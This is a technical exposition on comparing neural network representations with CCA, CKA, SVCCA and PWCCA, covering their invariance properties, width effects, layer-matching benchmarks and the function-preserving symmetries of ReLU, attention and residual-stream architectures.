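For an invertible matrix $A$, any output $Xw$ of the original layer is also an output of the transformed layer $XA$, because $Xw = (XA)(A^{-1}w)$. The two layers therefore span the same subspace, so CCA searches the same set of outputs for both. Centering removes constant shifts, so CCA is invariant to every invertible affine transformation.

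Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general result. Two orthonormal bases of the same subspace differ only by an orthogonal matrix $B$, so $Q_{XA} = Q_X B$. If an index is invariant to orthogonal transformation, applying it to $Q_X$ instead of $X$ makes it invariant to every invertible linear map. CKA becomes a form of CCA in this way:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_2}{p_1}}\ \mathrm{CKA}(Q_X, Q_Y).$$

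For layers of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation is linear CKA after whitening. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) partly whiten $X$ to move gradually from an index that ignores only rotations to one that ignores every invertible linear map.

The invariance can save computation. Raghu and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to each channel of a convolutional layer before running CCA. The transform is a rotation in complex coordinates, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. If the image set contains every shifted copy of each image, the transform also splits the large covariance matrices into small independent blocks.

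### No stopping point between rotation and full linear invariance

It might seem reasonable to ask for an index that ignores rotations and the scale of each unit, but is still sensitive to other linear maps. No such index exists. The singular value decomposition writes any invertible matrix as $A = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ multiplies each coordinate by its own positive number. An index that ignores both kinds of change gives

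$$s(XU\Sigma V^\top, Y) = s(XU\Sigma, Y) = s(XU, Y) = s(X, Y).$$

For example, the map from $(c, s)$ to $(c, c + s)$ consists of a rotation, then a rescaling of the two coordinates by about 1.62 and 0.62, then another orthogonal transformation, although the map as a whole is neither a rotation nor a rescaling of single units.

A measure that ignores the scale of each unit must therefore either give up rotation invariance or ignore every invertible linear map. Pairing units by their correlation ignores each unit's scale but gives up rotation invariance, because a rotation that mixes the units changes the correlations.

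### The width theorem

Invariance to invertible linear maps has a cost when a layer has many units. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if an index $s$ has this invariance in its first argument, and $X$ and $Y$ are $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, then

$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) \quad \text{for every } Z.$$

$X$ and $Y$ can have rank $n$ only if there are at least as many units as inputs, so $p \geq n$. If $p = n$, both matrices are invertible, and $A = X^{-1}Y$ gives $XA = Y$. If $p > n$, we add $p - n$ rows to $X$ that form a basis for the vectors orthogonal to all its rows. The enlarged matrix $X'$ is square and invertible. We enlarge $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way and set $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $X'A = Y'$, and the top $n$ rows give $XA = Y$. Since $A$ is invertible, $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$.

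Setting $Z = X$ gives $s(Y, X) = s(X, X) = 1$. Any two layers that meet the condition therefore have a similarity of 1, even if one is trained and the other is random noise. Debiasing the index cannot fix this, because the theorem covers every index with the invariance.

Centering lowers the threshold by one. Each column of a centered matrix sums to zero, so the matrix has rank at most $n - 1$, and the same proof works within the $(n-1)$-dimensional space of such columns. With four pictures, three linearly independent units are enough, so the layer $(c, s, cs)$ has a CCA score of 1 with any three linearly independent units of centered noise. For CCA, only one of the two layers needs to reach this rank, since its subspace then contains every possible centered output.

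The score rises well before a layer reaches the threshold. For two unrelated layers of Gaussian noise, the expected value of $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is $p_2/(n-1)$, where $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 512 units, this is 0.05 for 10,000 inputs and 0.51 for 1,000. On image classifiers, Williams and colleagues compared metrics that ignore permutations, rotations or invertible linear maps, and found that those with broader invariance needed more inputs to reach a stable value.

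Convolutional layers are the main practical problem, because they compute each channel at every position in the image. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some of these layers have more units than the training set has examples. When Raghu and colleagues compare the same layer in two networks, they treat each position as a separate input, so the matrix has one column per channel and many more rows. This also narrows the invariance, because a linear map can then mix channels but not positions. Williams and colleagues show that a rotation-invariant metric on the usual flattened matrix treats images with scrambled pixels as equivalent to the originals, if every image is scrambled the same way.

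### How CKA and CCA weight directions

The singular value decomposition also shows exactly how linear CKA and CCA differ. Write $X = U_X \Sigma_X V_X^\top$. The columns $u_X^i$ of $U_X$ are an orthonormal basis of the layer's subspace, so they can serve as $Q_X$. This gives

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2.$$

The Gram matrix is $XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_X^i\, u_X^i (u_X^i)^\top$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda_X^i$ is the squared singular value and measures how much the activations vary along direction $i$. Substituting this and the same expression for $YY^\top$ into the CKA formula gives

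$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j\, \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

Both formulas add up the same squared overlaps. CCA counts them equally, while CKA multiplies each by the two eigenvalues.

For $X = (3c, s)$ and $Y = (c, 3s)$, the shared directions are $c/2$ and $s/2$. Their eigenvalues are 36 and 4 in $X$, but 4 and 36 in $Y$. The overlaps are 1 for color with color and for shape with shape, and 0 otherwise, so CCA is 1. For linear CKA, the formula gives the same score as the Gram matrices did:

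$$\frac{36 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 36}{\sqrt{36^2 + 4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2 + 36^2}} = \frac{288}{1312} \approx 0.22.$$

CCA sometimes gives a lower similarity score than CKA. If one layer is $(3c,\ 0.01s)$ and the other is $(3c,\ 0.01cs)$, CKA is almost exactly 1, but mean CCA is only 0.5 because it gives the tiny second unit as much weight as the color unit. If that unit is only noise, the low score doesn't reflect a meaningful difference between the layers.

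Kornblith and colleagues describe a compromise based on canonical ridge, a regularized form of CCA. It replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ in the CKA formula with $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$. At $\kappa = 0$ all directions count equally, as in CCA, and as $\kappa$ grows the score approaches linear CKA. For $(3c, s)$ and $(c, 3s)$ the score is 1 at $\kappa = 0$, 0.85 at $\kappa = 4$ and 0.38 at $\kappa = 36$. Kornblith and colleagues consider the method less useful for exploratory analysis because no value of $\kappa$ is clearly the right one.

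### SVCCA removes small directions

Raghu and colleagues designed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to keep noise out of the comparison. It finds each layer's principal directions, keeps the largest ones that together account for 99% of the variance, and computes the mean canonical correlation between the two layers' remaining directions. Plain CCA also tends to be numerically unstable when some directions have very little variance, because whitening magnifies them. Removing the smallest directions reduces this problem.

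They had evidence that trained networks need only a few directions. In an image classifier with a 512-unit layer, they projected the activations onto the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest. Accuracy stayed nearly the same as with the full layer, without retraining. When they kept individual units instead, chosen at random or by activation size, they needed far more than 25 to match that accuracy.

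The truncation breaks the invariance because stretching a layer can change which directions SVCCA keeps. In the layer $(9c, s)$, color has 98.8% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both units. In $(10c, s)$, color has 99.01%, so SVCCA drops shape. SVCCA gives $(9c, s)$ and $(c, 9s)$ a score of 1, but $(10c, s)$ and $(c, 10s)$ a score of 0, because it compares only color in one with only shape in the other. Plain CCA gives 1 in both cases. Kornblith and colleagues list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear maps only if the retained subspace stays the same.

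The effect is usually much smaller in real networks. Batch normalization rescales each channel separately, so CCA should give the layers before and after it a score of 1. Raghu and colleagues found an SVCCA score slightly below 1, which they attributed to a change in the retained directions. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* rescaled the channels of a network directly and found that the untruncated canonical correlations stayed at 1 up to rounding error.

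### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keep all the directions but weight them by importance. They compared each layer during training with its final state. Many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off, which suggested that those directions were noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

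$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical variable of $X$ (the reader's output, scaled to length 1) and $x_j$ is the activation vector of unit $j$. A canonical variable gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the layer's activity. When Morcos and colleagues mixed a shared signal with unrelated noise, the plain mean underestimated the shared part as the number of noise directions grew. PWCCA was largely unaffected, and SVCCA fell in between.

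The weights depend on the original activations, so stretching the layer changes them. For $(3c, s)$ and $(c, s + cs)$, the canonical correlations are 1 for color and 0.71 for shape. Color has three times the weight of shape, so PWCCA is 0.93. Replacing $(3c, s)$ with $(c, 3s)$ leaves the correlations unchanged but gives shape three times the weight of color, which lowers PWCCA to 0.78.

Even a rotation can change PWCCA, because its weights sum the absolute values of dot products rather than their squares. The layer $(c, c + s)$ has a PWCCA of 0.90 with $(c, s + cs)$, and rotating the first layer by 45 degrees lowers this to 0.85. The score also depends on which layer supplies the weights, so it is not symmetric. Squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains, which is invariant to rotations of $X$.

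Kornblith and colleagues therefore list PWCCA as invariant to neither invertible linear nor orthogonal transformations, whereas *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* lists it as invariant to every invertible linear map. This invariance holds when a layer is compared with its own transformed copy, because all the canonical correlations are then 1 and their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights. It fails when some of the correlations are lower, as the examples show.

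### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues argued for CKA over CCA mainly with the layer-matching test, which checks whether a layer's most similar layer in another copy of the network, as scored by an index, is the one at the same depth. They ran it on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. In the Transformers they recorded activations at four points in each sublayer, so the table gives a range for them. PWCCA and linear regression are not symmetric, so for these they added the scores from both directions.

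| Index | Linear maps that never change the score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | All invertible | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | All invertible | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean | Those that keep the same subspace after truncation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | Those that keep the same subspace after truncation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
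| PWCCA | Permutations, isotropic scaling | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | Rotations, isotropic scaling | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, isotropic scaling | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The convolutional networks had nine layers, excluding the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Most of the CCA variants did no better than that, and no truncation threshold made SVCCA work well. Layer width probably explains part of this. The first layers have 16 channels of 32 by 32 positions, or 16,384 units if each position counts separately. On the 50,000 training images, the noise formula above gives a layer that wide a score of 0.33 with any narrower layer, even an unrelated one, so wide layers could look like the best match for every layer. Every index did much better than chance in the Transformers, where all layers had the same width and the comparison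 used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Later results confirm CKA's advantage in convolutional networks but not its reliability elsewhere. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) repeated the test with ten networks each of two image classifiers. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, linear CKA succeeded 96.11% of the time and PWCCA succeeded 12.50% of the time. In ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer, linear CKA succeeded 34.81% of the time and PWCCA 8.33%. ResNet-18 has eight blocks and ViT-Ti has twelve, so PWCCA performed exactly at chance in both. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) applies the same test to a new index, with linear CKA as the reference.

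A high success rate shows that an index responds to some property that changes with depth and recurs across random starting weights. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* treats success on a similar test as a sign that a method captures "fundamental computational properties of each layer". But the property may be unrelated to how the layer computes. For example, if the number of directions that hold 99% of the variance differed between layers and was stable across copies, an index that compared only that number would pass.

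The test may even penalize an index that is good at detecting mechanisms. It counts a match as correct only when the layers are at the same depth, yet He and colleagues' parity networks carried the answer in different numbers of units while reaching the same accuracy. An index sensitive to such differences would give corresponding layers a lower score and might pick the wrong layer. The test also uses only the order of the scores. An index passes whether the correct layer scores 0.51 and the others 0.50, or the correct layer scores 0.99 and the others 0.10, so the success rate doesn't show how much two networks share at a score of 0.9.

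In the Transformer results, CCA passes the test but misses a consistent difference between layers. Two of the four recording points come just before and just after an operation that multiplies each channel by its own factor. This operation is an invertible linear map, so mean CCA succeeded 85.3% of the time at both points. Linear CKA's success rate rose from 78.6% before the operation to 95.6% after it. After the rescaling, CKA also showed that attention sublayers resembled one another more than they resembled the feed-forward sublayers between them. This pattern recurred across the ten networks, but CCA could not detect it because it depended on the scale of individual channels.

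## When the rest of a network can undo a transformation, and when it cannot

Researchers usually justify an index that ignores linear maps by pointing out that the next layer could undo them. Let $X$ be a layer's activation matrix and $W$ the next layer's weights. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW.$$

By the compensation identity, a network with activations $XA$ and weights $A^{-1}W$ passes the same sums to the next nonlinearity as the original network, so everything after that point is unchanged. Similarly, if the same vector $b$ is added to every input's activations, subtracting $b^\top W$ from the next layer's bias restores the original sums. Kornblith and colleagues accept that such a change does not appear to alter how the network operates, although they reject invariance to all invertible maps for other reasons.

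The identity covers only the components that read the layer. The weights before the layer must also be able to produce $XA$, and a nonlinearity often prevents this. Whether an invariance is harmless therefore depends on the architecture and on which solution training reaches.

### Matching readers and fixed readers

The identity compares two networks, each with readers that fit its own activations. For example, changing the activations from $(3c, s)$ to $(c, 3s)$ leaves both outputs the same as long as the color and shape readers are adjusted to match.

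If the transformed activations go to the original readers, the output becomes $XAW$ and the identity no longer applies. For example, rotating $(3c, s)$ by 90 degrees gives $(-s, 3c)$. The old color reader $(1/3, 0)$ now outputs $-s/3$, a negative multiple of the shape, instead of the color $c$. CKA and CCA between the original and rotated activations are both 1.

Researchers often use fixed readers, for example when they apply one model's probe to another model or copy activations from one network into another. Braun and colleagues simulated the problem with two-layer linear networks. They fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer, then changed both weight matrices in small random steps while keeping the network's output exactly the same. The decoder's error rose quickly because it stayed fixed while the network's output weights changed along with the hidden layer.

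When two layers of equal width have a CKA or CCA score of exactly 1, linear readouts of the second layer can match those of the first, but the second network may not contain those readouts.

### What each architecture can cancel

A hidden layer computes $\sigma(Z)$, where $Z$ holds the weighted sums and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. The weights before the layer can replace $Z$ with $ZB$ for any matrix $B$. The next weights can cancel the effect if

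$$\sigma(ZB) = \sigma(Z)A$$

for some invertible $A$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use this condition to derive the function-preserving changes for many common components.

Few matrices satisfy this condition for ReLU. ReLU bends at zero, so a unit that receives a mixture such as $z_1 + z_2$ bends where $z_1 + z_2 = 0$. The original units bend only where $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 0$, and no linear combination of them can bend anywhere else. Each new unit must therefore depend on a single old one. The sign must also stay the same, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is positive only where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is zero. This leaves reordering the units and multiplying each by its own positive factor $\alpha$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, dividing the unit's outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels the scaling.

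Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond permutation and positive rescaling. For instance, if a unit's sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call these additional symmetries hidden. In their experiments, according to Zhao and colleagues, hidden symmetries became less likely as the input and the layers grew wider and more likely as the network grew deeper.

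In an attention head, no nonlinearity separates the query weights from the key weights. The head multiplies one position's activations by $W_Q$ to get a query and another's by $W_K$ to get a key, and the dot product of the two helps to set how much information moves between the positions. Because

$$(W_Q A)(W_K A^{-\top})^\top = W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top,$$

any invertible change to the queries has a matching change to the keys that leaves the dot products as they were. The values that the head passes on and its output weights have the same freedom. Many language models, however, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. This step comes between the weights and the dot product, so $A$ must also commute with those rotations, and most choices of $A$ no longer work.

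The residual stream of a Transformer is a running sum to which each attention and feed-forward sublayer adds its output. In many models, each sublayer reads the stream through RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each channel by a learned factor. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change the root mean square, so the network's output stays the same if we merge the learned factors into the next weights, multiply everything that writes to the stream by $Q$, and multiply everything that reads from it by $Q^\top$. Engineers use this to compress Transformers. Scaling the whole stream doesn't affect the sublayers either, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in RMSNorm that prevents division by zero. Stretching one direction changes the root mean square by a different factor for each input, which no fixed weights can cancel.

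The table compares these freedoms with the transformations that leave linear CKA and CCA unchanged. It applies to networks without hidden symmetries or position-dependent rotations, and a change counts as cancelled only if the output stays the same for every possible input. "Rotations" include reflections.

| Recorded activations | Changes that other weights can cancel | Cancelled changes that lower CKA | Linear changes that CKA ignores and no weights cancel | Linear changes that CCA ignores and no weights cancel |
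|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden layer | Permutation, positive rescaling of single units | Unequal rescaling | Rotations that mix units | All maps that mix units |
| Tanh hidden layer | Permutation, sign flips | None | Rotations that mix units, overall scaling | All maps that mix or rescale units |
| Purely linear stage | Every invertible map | Stretching | None | None |
| Queries of one attention head | Every invertible map, with a matching change to the keys | Stretching | None | None |
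| Residual stream with RMSNorm | One rotation shared by all layers, overall scaling | None | A different rotation at each layer | Also every stretch |

The third column lists sources of false alarms for CKA. CCA has no such column because it is invariant to every cancellable change in the table. The last two columns list sources of false matches. CCA's invariances exactly match the cancellable changes for linear stages and attention queries, while CKA's come close to matching those for a residual stream. Neither measure's invariances match the cancellable changes for a ReLU layer, where researchers have used both measures most.

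Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream must keep the same rotation throughout. If the stream is rotated by $Q_1$ before a sublayer and by a different $Q_2$ after it, the network is not just a rewritten copy of the original, yet CKA can be 1 at both points. CKA also ignores constant shifts, but adding a vector to the stream generally changes its root mean square differently for each input.

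### A false alarm and a false match in ReLU networks

The layers $(3c, s)$ and $(c, 3s)$ have a CKA of 0.22, but they can belong to two ReLU networks that compute the same function. One network has the hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(6c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s)$, with outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. On the four pictures, the color unit is 6 for red and 0 for blue, and the shape unit is 2 for squares and 0 for circles, so centering gives $(3c, s)$. The other network has the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(2c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(6s)$, with outgoing weights $3a_1$ and $a_2/3$, and centering gives $(c, 3s)$. The units of the two networks match one to one except for scale, and the outgoing weights cancel the difference in scale, so the outputs are equal for all values of $c$ and $s$.

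Replacing the factor 3 with a general factor $t$ gives a CKA of $2t^2/(t^4 + 1)$, which is 0.02 at $t = 10$. CKA between two ReLU networks that compute the same function and have matching units can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, while CCA is 1 for every $t$.

For a false match, compare the network with units $\mathrm{ReLU}(6c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s)$ to one with the units

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{3c - s + 4}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{3c + s + 4}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

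On the four pictures, the sums in these units are never negative, so ReLU has no effect. The centered layer is $(3c, s)$ rotated by 45 degrees, and CKA is 1. Rotating the outgoing weights and adjusting the bias makes the network give the same output as the original on all four pictures.

A purple square has $c = 0$. In the original network, the color unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$, the same as for blue, so the network does not distinguish purple from blue. In the rotated network, the reader that recovers the color unit's value gives 0 for blue, 3 for purple and 6 for red. The original network applies a threshold to color, while the rotated one passes color through unchanged. The four pictures don't show this difference because none has an intermediate color. Zhao and colleagues use "data-dependent symmetry" for a change that preserves the output on a particular set of inputs but not necessarily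 on others.

With enough inputs, this false match would disappear. If two ReLU layers receive the same inputs directly, the inputs fill the whole space, and no two units in a layer bend in the same place, one layer can't be an exact rotation of the other unless the rotation just reorders the units. Any other rotation would mix units together and produce some that bend in several places, but a ReLU unit bends in only one. This argument applies only when the score is exactly 1. With a slightly lower score, the networks can still have a difference like the threshold, especially if few inputs fall in the range where they differ.

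### Why plain gradient descent favors rotation

Kornblith and colleagues have a separate argument for ignoring rotations but not other linear maps, based on how networks learn. Suppose a linear reader $w$ learns a target $y$ from the layer $X$ by gradient descent on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\|Xw - y\|^2$. With step size $\eta$, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, X^\top (Xw - y).$$

A reader $v$ of the transformed layer $XA$ follows the same rule with $XA$ in place of $X$. To compare the two, write $w = Av$, which gives the equivalent reader of the original layer. Its steps are

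$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, AA^\top X^\top (Xw - y).$$

If $A$ is a rotation, $AA^\top = I$ and the two readers learn in the same way. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians, as is common, a rotation doesn't change their distribution either. Any other linear map, apart from uniform scaling, changes how fast the reader learns along some directions relative to others.

For example, suppose a reader learns the target $c + s$ from the layer $(3c, s)$, starting from zero weights with $\eta = 0.02$. Each step multiplies the remaining error in color by $1 - 36\eta = 0.28$ and the remaining error in shape by $1 - 4\eta = 0.92$. After ten steps, the reader has learned color almost perfectly but only 57% of shape. It would learn shape almost perfectly and only 57% of color from $(c, 3s)$, and it would learn exactly the same thing from a rotated copy of $(3c, s)$ as from the original. CCA gives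 every pair of these layers a score of 1, while CKA gives a lower score to the pairs that lead to different learning.

With enough steps, the readers in this example all reach the same solution. Their solutions still differ if training stops early or if there are more weights than the data can determine, in which case Kornblith and colleagues note that the solution depends on the scale of the input. As further evidence that scale affects training, they cite similar results for infinitely wide neural networks and the popularity of batch normalization. They also found that image classifiers with different random starting weights developed similar large principal components, so the scale information that CCA discards is at least partly consistent across networks.

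The argument supports CKA as a measure of what a new network would learn from a layer's activations, but gives less support for using it to measure what a trained network computes. In a ReLU network, it implies that inserting a fixed rotation between the nonlinearity and the next weights wouldn't affect training on average, but an ordinary network has no such rotation. The argument also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, adapts the step size for each weight separately, so training with it is not invariant to rotation.

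Gradient descent also limits which of the rescaled ReLU networks training can reach. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (2022) describes a known result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps: in linear and ReLU-like networks, the imbalance between layers never changes. For a single ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$ (including the bias) and outgoing weights $a$, the proof is short. Multiplying $w$ by $\alpha$ and $a$ by $1/\alpha$ doesn't change the loss $L$, so the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. At $\alpha = 1$ this means that

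$$w \cdot \nabla_w L - a \cdot \nabla_a L = 0.$$

Under gradient flow, the left side is proportional to the rate at which $\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2$ changes, so this difference stays constant. A unit that starts with tiny weights ends with incoming and outgoing weights of nearly equal size, so its contribution to the output determines its scale. At most one of the two networks with a CKA of 0.22 could arise this way. Standard starting weights aren't tiny, and real training takes finite steps, so some imbalance can remain. A penalty on the squared size of the weights, a common form of regularization, shrinks this imbalance over time.

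### Two-layer linear networks with the same function

How much freedom remains after training is easiest to study in two-layer linear networks, where Braun and colleagues derived every solution exactly. The network computes $W_2 W_1 x$ and minimizes the mean squared error on the training data. If the hidden layer is wide enough, every pair of weight matrices with the lowest possible error satisfies

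$$W_2 W_1 \Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ the covariance of the targets with the inputs. They call the set of all such pairs the solution manifold. By the compensation identity, any invertible map of the hidden layer leads from one solution to another.

The hidden layer may also carry input directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the target, provided that the output weights can cancel them. As a result, the table of dot products between hidden activations can take almost any form. The main restriction is that the hidden layer must keep the relevant directions separable from the irrelevant ones. This freedom let the researchers arrange the items of their hierarchy task in the shape of an elephant.

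They then looked at solutions that are minimal in some respect. Requiring the smallest overall map $W_2W_1$ leaves the hidden activations on the training data as free as before. Two stricter rules remove almost all the freedom:

- minimizing $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, the size of the hidden activations plus the output weights (here each column of $X$ is one input to the network);
- minimizing $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, the size of all the weights.

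Under either rule, the hidden activations are unique up to a rotation or reflection, and their Gram matrix depends only on the training data. CKA ignores rotations and reflections, so two networks that solve the same task under the same rule have a CKA of exactly 1.

However, the two rules can give different Gram matrices. In the hierarchy task, minimizing activations and output weights gave a matrix that followed the hierarchy, while minimizing all the weights gave one that mixed the hierarchy with the similarities between the inputs. The two matrices coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, networks with the same function can score below 1 only because they minimize different quantities.

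Braun and colleagues tested how this affects comparisons by taking random walks through each set of solutions. RSA scores between unconstrained solutions rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between solutions under the strict rules stayed constant. Linear regression from one hidden layer to another was also unreliable. Over ten random walks, its accuracy depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched, because unconstrained layers carry extra input directions that help predict any other layer.

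### Why weight noise selects a representation and input noise does not

If training tended to find minimal solutions, similarity scores would be more trustworthy. Braun and colleagues asked what advantages such solutions have. Adding random noise of variance $\sigma_x^2$ to the inputs increases the expected loss by

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\,\|W_2 W_1\|_F^2.$$

Robustness to input noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which stays the same when $W_2$ compensates for a change in $W_1$. It can therefore be used to choose between functions, but not between hidden layers that support the same function. The same is true of error on new data, because the network's predictions also depend only on the product. A network can thus generalize as well as possible with a nearly arbitrary hidden layer.

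Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise, it increases the expected loss by an amount proportional to

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2,$$

plus a constant. Here a compensated change doesn't cancel, because stretching the hidden layer enlarges one term and shrinks the other. The networks that are most robust to weight noise are exactly those that minimize the activations and output weights together.

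The color-and-shape layer shows the trade-off between small activations and small output weights. Suppose a linear network outputs both features from the hidden layer $(\alpha c, \beta s)$, using the output weights $(1/\alpha, 0)$ and $(0, 1/\beta)$. The squared activations on the four pictures add up to $4\alpha^2 + 4\beta^2$, and the squared output weights add up to $1/\alpha^2 + 1/\beta^2$. The sum of these two quantities is 41.1 for both $(3c, s)$ and $(c, 3s)$, and its minimum is 8, at $\alpha^2 = \beta^2 = 1/2$. If both networks moved to this minimum, their layers would match up to rotation and their CKA would rise from 0.22 to 1.

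Braun and colleagues suggest that regularization that favors small weights could have this effect in practice, but their analysis does not model any learning algorithm. In their view, researchers have to justify the link between function and representation in each case.

### How far the result extends to ReLU networks

Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. Starting from small weights, the network learned a hidden layer that grouped the images by digit. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This condition is weaker than preserving the function, because the network's confidence and its answers on new images could change. However, they could erase the digit structure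 from the hidden layer's Gram matrix with changes that preserve the output exactly.

They tested such changes on eight trained networks. Rescaling units, duplicating them and adding units with no outgoing weight made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise. Duplication did the least harm because the noise partly averages out over the copies. A fourth change, adding input weights in directions that never vary in the training data, made the networks sensitive to input noise but not to weight noise. None of the four raised the test error when there was almost no noise. These results agree with the linear theory, although the experiment covers only one task and one small architecture.

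Theiss and colleagues studied how much the representation in a network with one hidden layer can change while the network's function stays the same. They showed that all the function-preserving changes they considered amount to adding, duplicating or rescaling hidden units. The uncentered Gram matrix is a sum with one term per unit. With ReLU, rescaling can give each term any positive weight, and added units contribute their own terms. For a given function, consider the range of possible RSA scores against a fixed reference, such as a brain recording. As the hidden layer grows, this range widens or stays the same until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

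If none of the $P$ inputs is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), the limits are as wide as possible, and a network computing any function can have an RSA correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or $-1$ with any reference. This is proven to hold when the layer has at least $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ more units than the function needs, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000. Careful comparisons typically use thousands of inputs, and real layers are much narrower than the proof requires for that many, though smaller distortions need fewer units. The result concerns Pearson correlations between uncentered tables of dot products, so the exact limits don't carry over to CKA.

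As in the linear case, minimizing the weights can make the Gram matrix unique again. Under conditions that the paper's small XOR networks satisfy, all networks that compute the same function with the smallest possible weights share one Gram matrix, whatever their width. The extra units vanish, and each remaining unit contributes to the Gram matrix in proportion to its effect on the output.

### What contravariance theory proves

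*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, argues that we should expect real networks to be similar. The name comes from an idea that Cao and Yamins stated informally in 2024, that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so any two solutions should be more alike. The new paper proves versions of this for networks with ReLU and with softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU.

Its theorems connect two kinds of alignment between layers, which the paper measures on the weighted sums before the nonlinearity. Two layers are weakly aligned if an invertible linear map plus a constant shift turns one into the other, which allows all the mixing of units that CCA ignores. Strong alignment allows no mixing, so each unit in one layer must match a single unit in the other, up to a scale factor for ReLU.

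One theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they are strongly aligned at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses. A ReLU unit is used if its sum crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer depends on its output. The proof uses the bend in ReLU. If the linear map between the networks at the earlier layer mixed two used units, the networks would bend at different inputs, and no linear map could align them at the next layer. The theorem does not apply to the rotated network in the purple square example because its ReLU units never switch off on the four pictures.

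The theorem also gives a lower bound on how many units must match, and this bound is higher for harder tasks. Let $m$ be the smallest number of units that a network of the given design must use in a layer to solve the task, and let $d$ be the layer's width. Then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units must match. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60 of them, at least 60 have a counterpart in the other network.

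Another theorem requires weak alignment only at the end of the network. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer has redundant units, then strong alignment extends backward from the last layer to each earlier one, except for a set of weights with zero volume. The paper calls this effect "zippering", after an observation about image classifiers similar to AlexNet, an early deep network. Copies with different random starting weights were close to linearly equivalent before each nonlinearity, less so after it, and closer again at the next layer's weighted sums.

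The paper shows that a linear CKA near 1 implies a good match up to rotation, scale and shift, which is a form of weak alignment. Given the theorems above, a score near 1 at two successive layers is evidence that the used units match individually, even though CKA ignores rotations. It is unclear how near to 1 the score must be. In the approximate version of the backward theorem, an error at the last layer can grow by a constant factor at each earlier layer, and the paper doesn't estimate these factors for any real network. If each factor were 2, the bound on the squared error would grow about a millionfold over ten layers.

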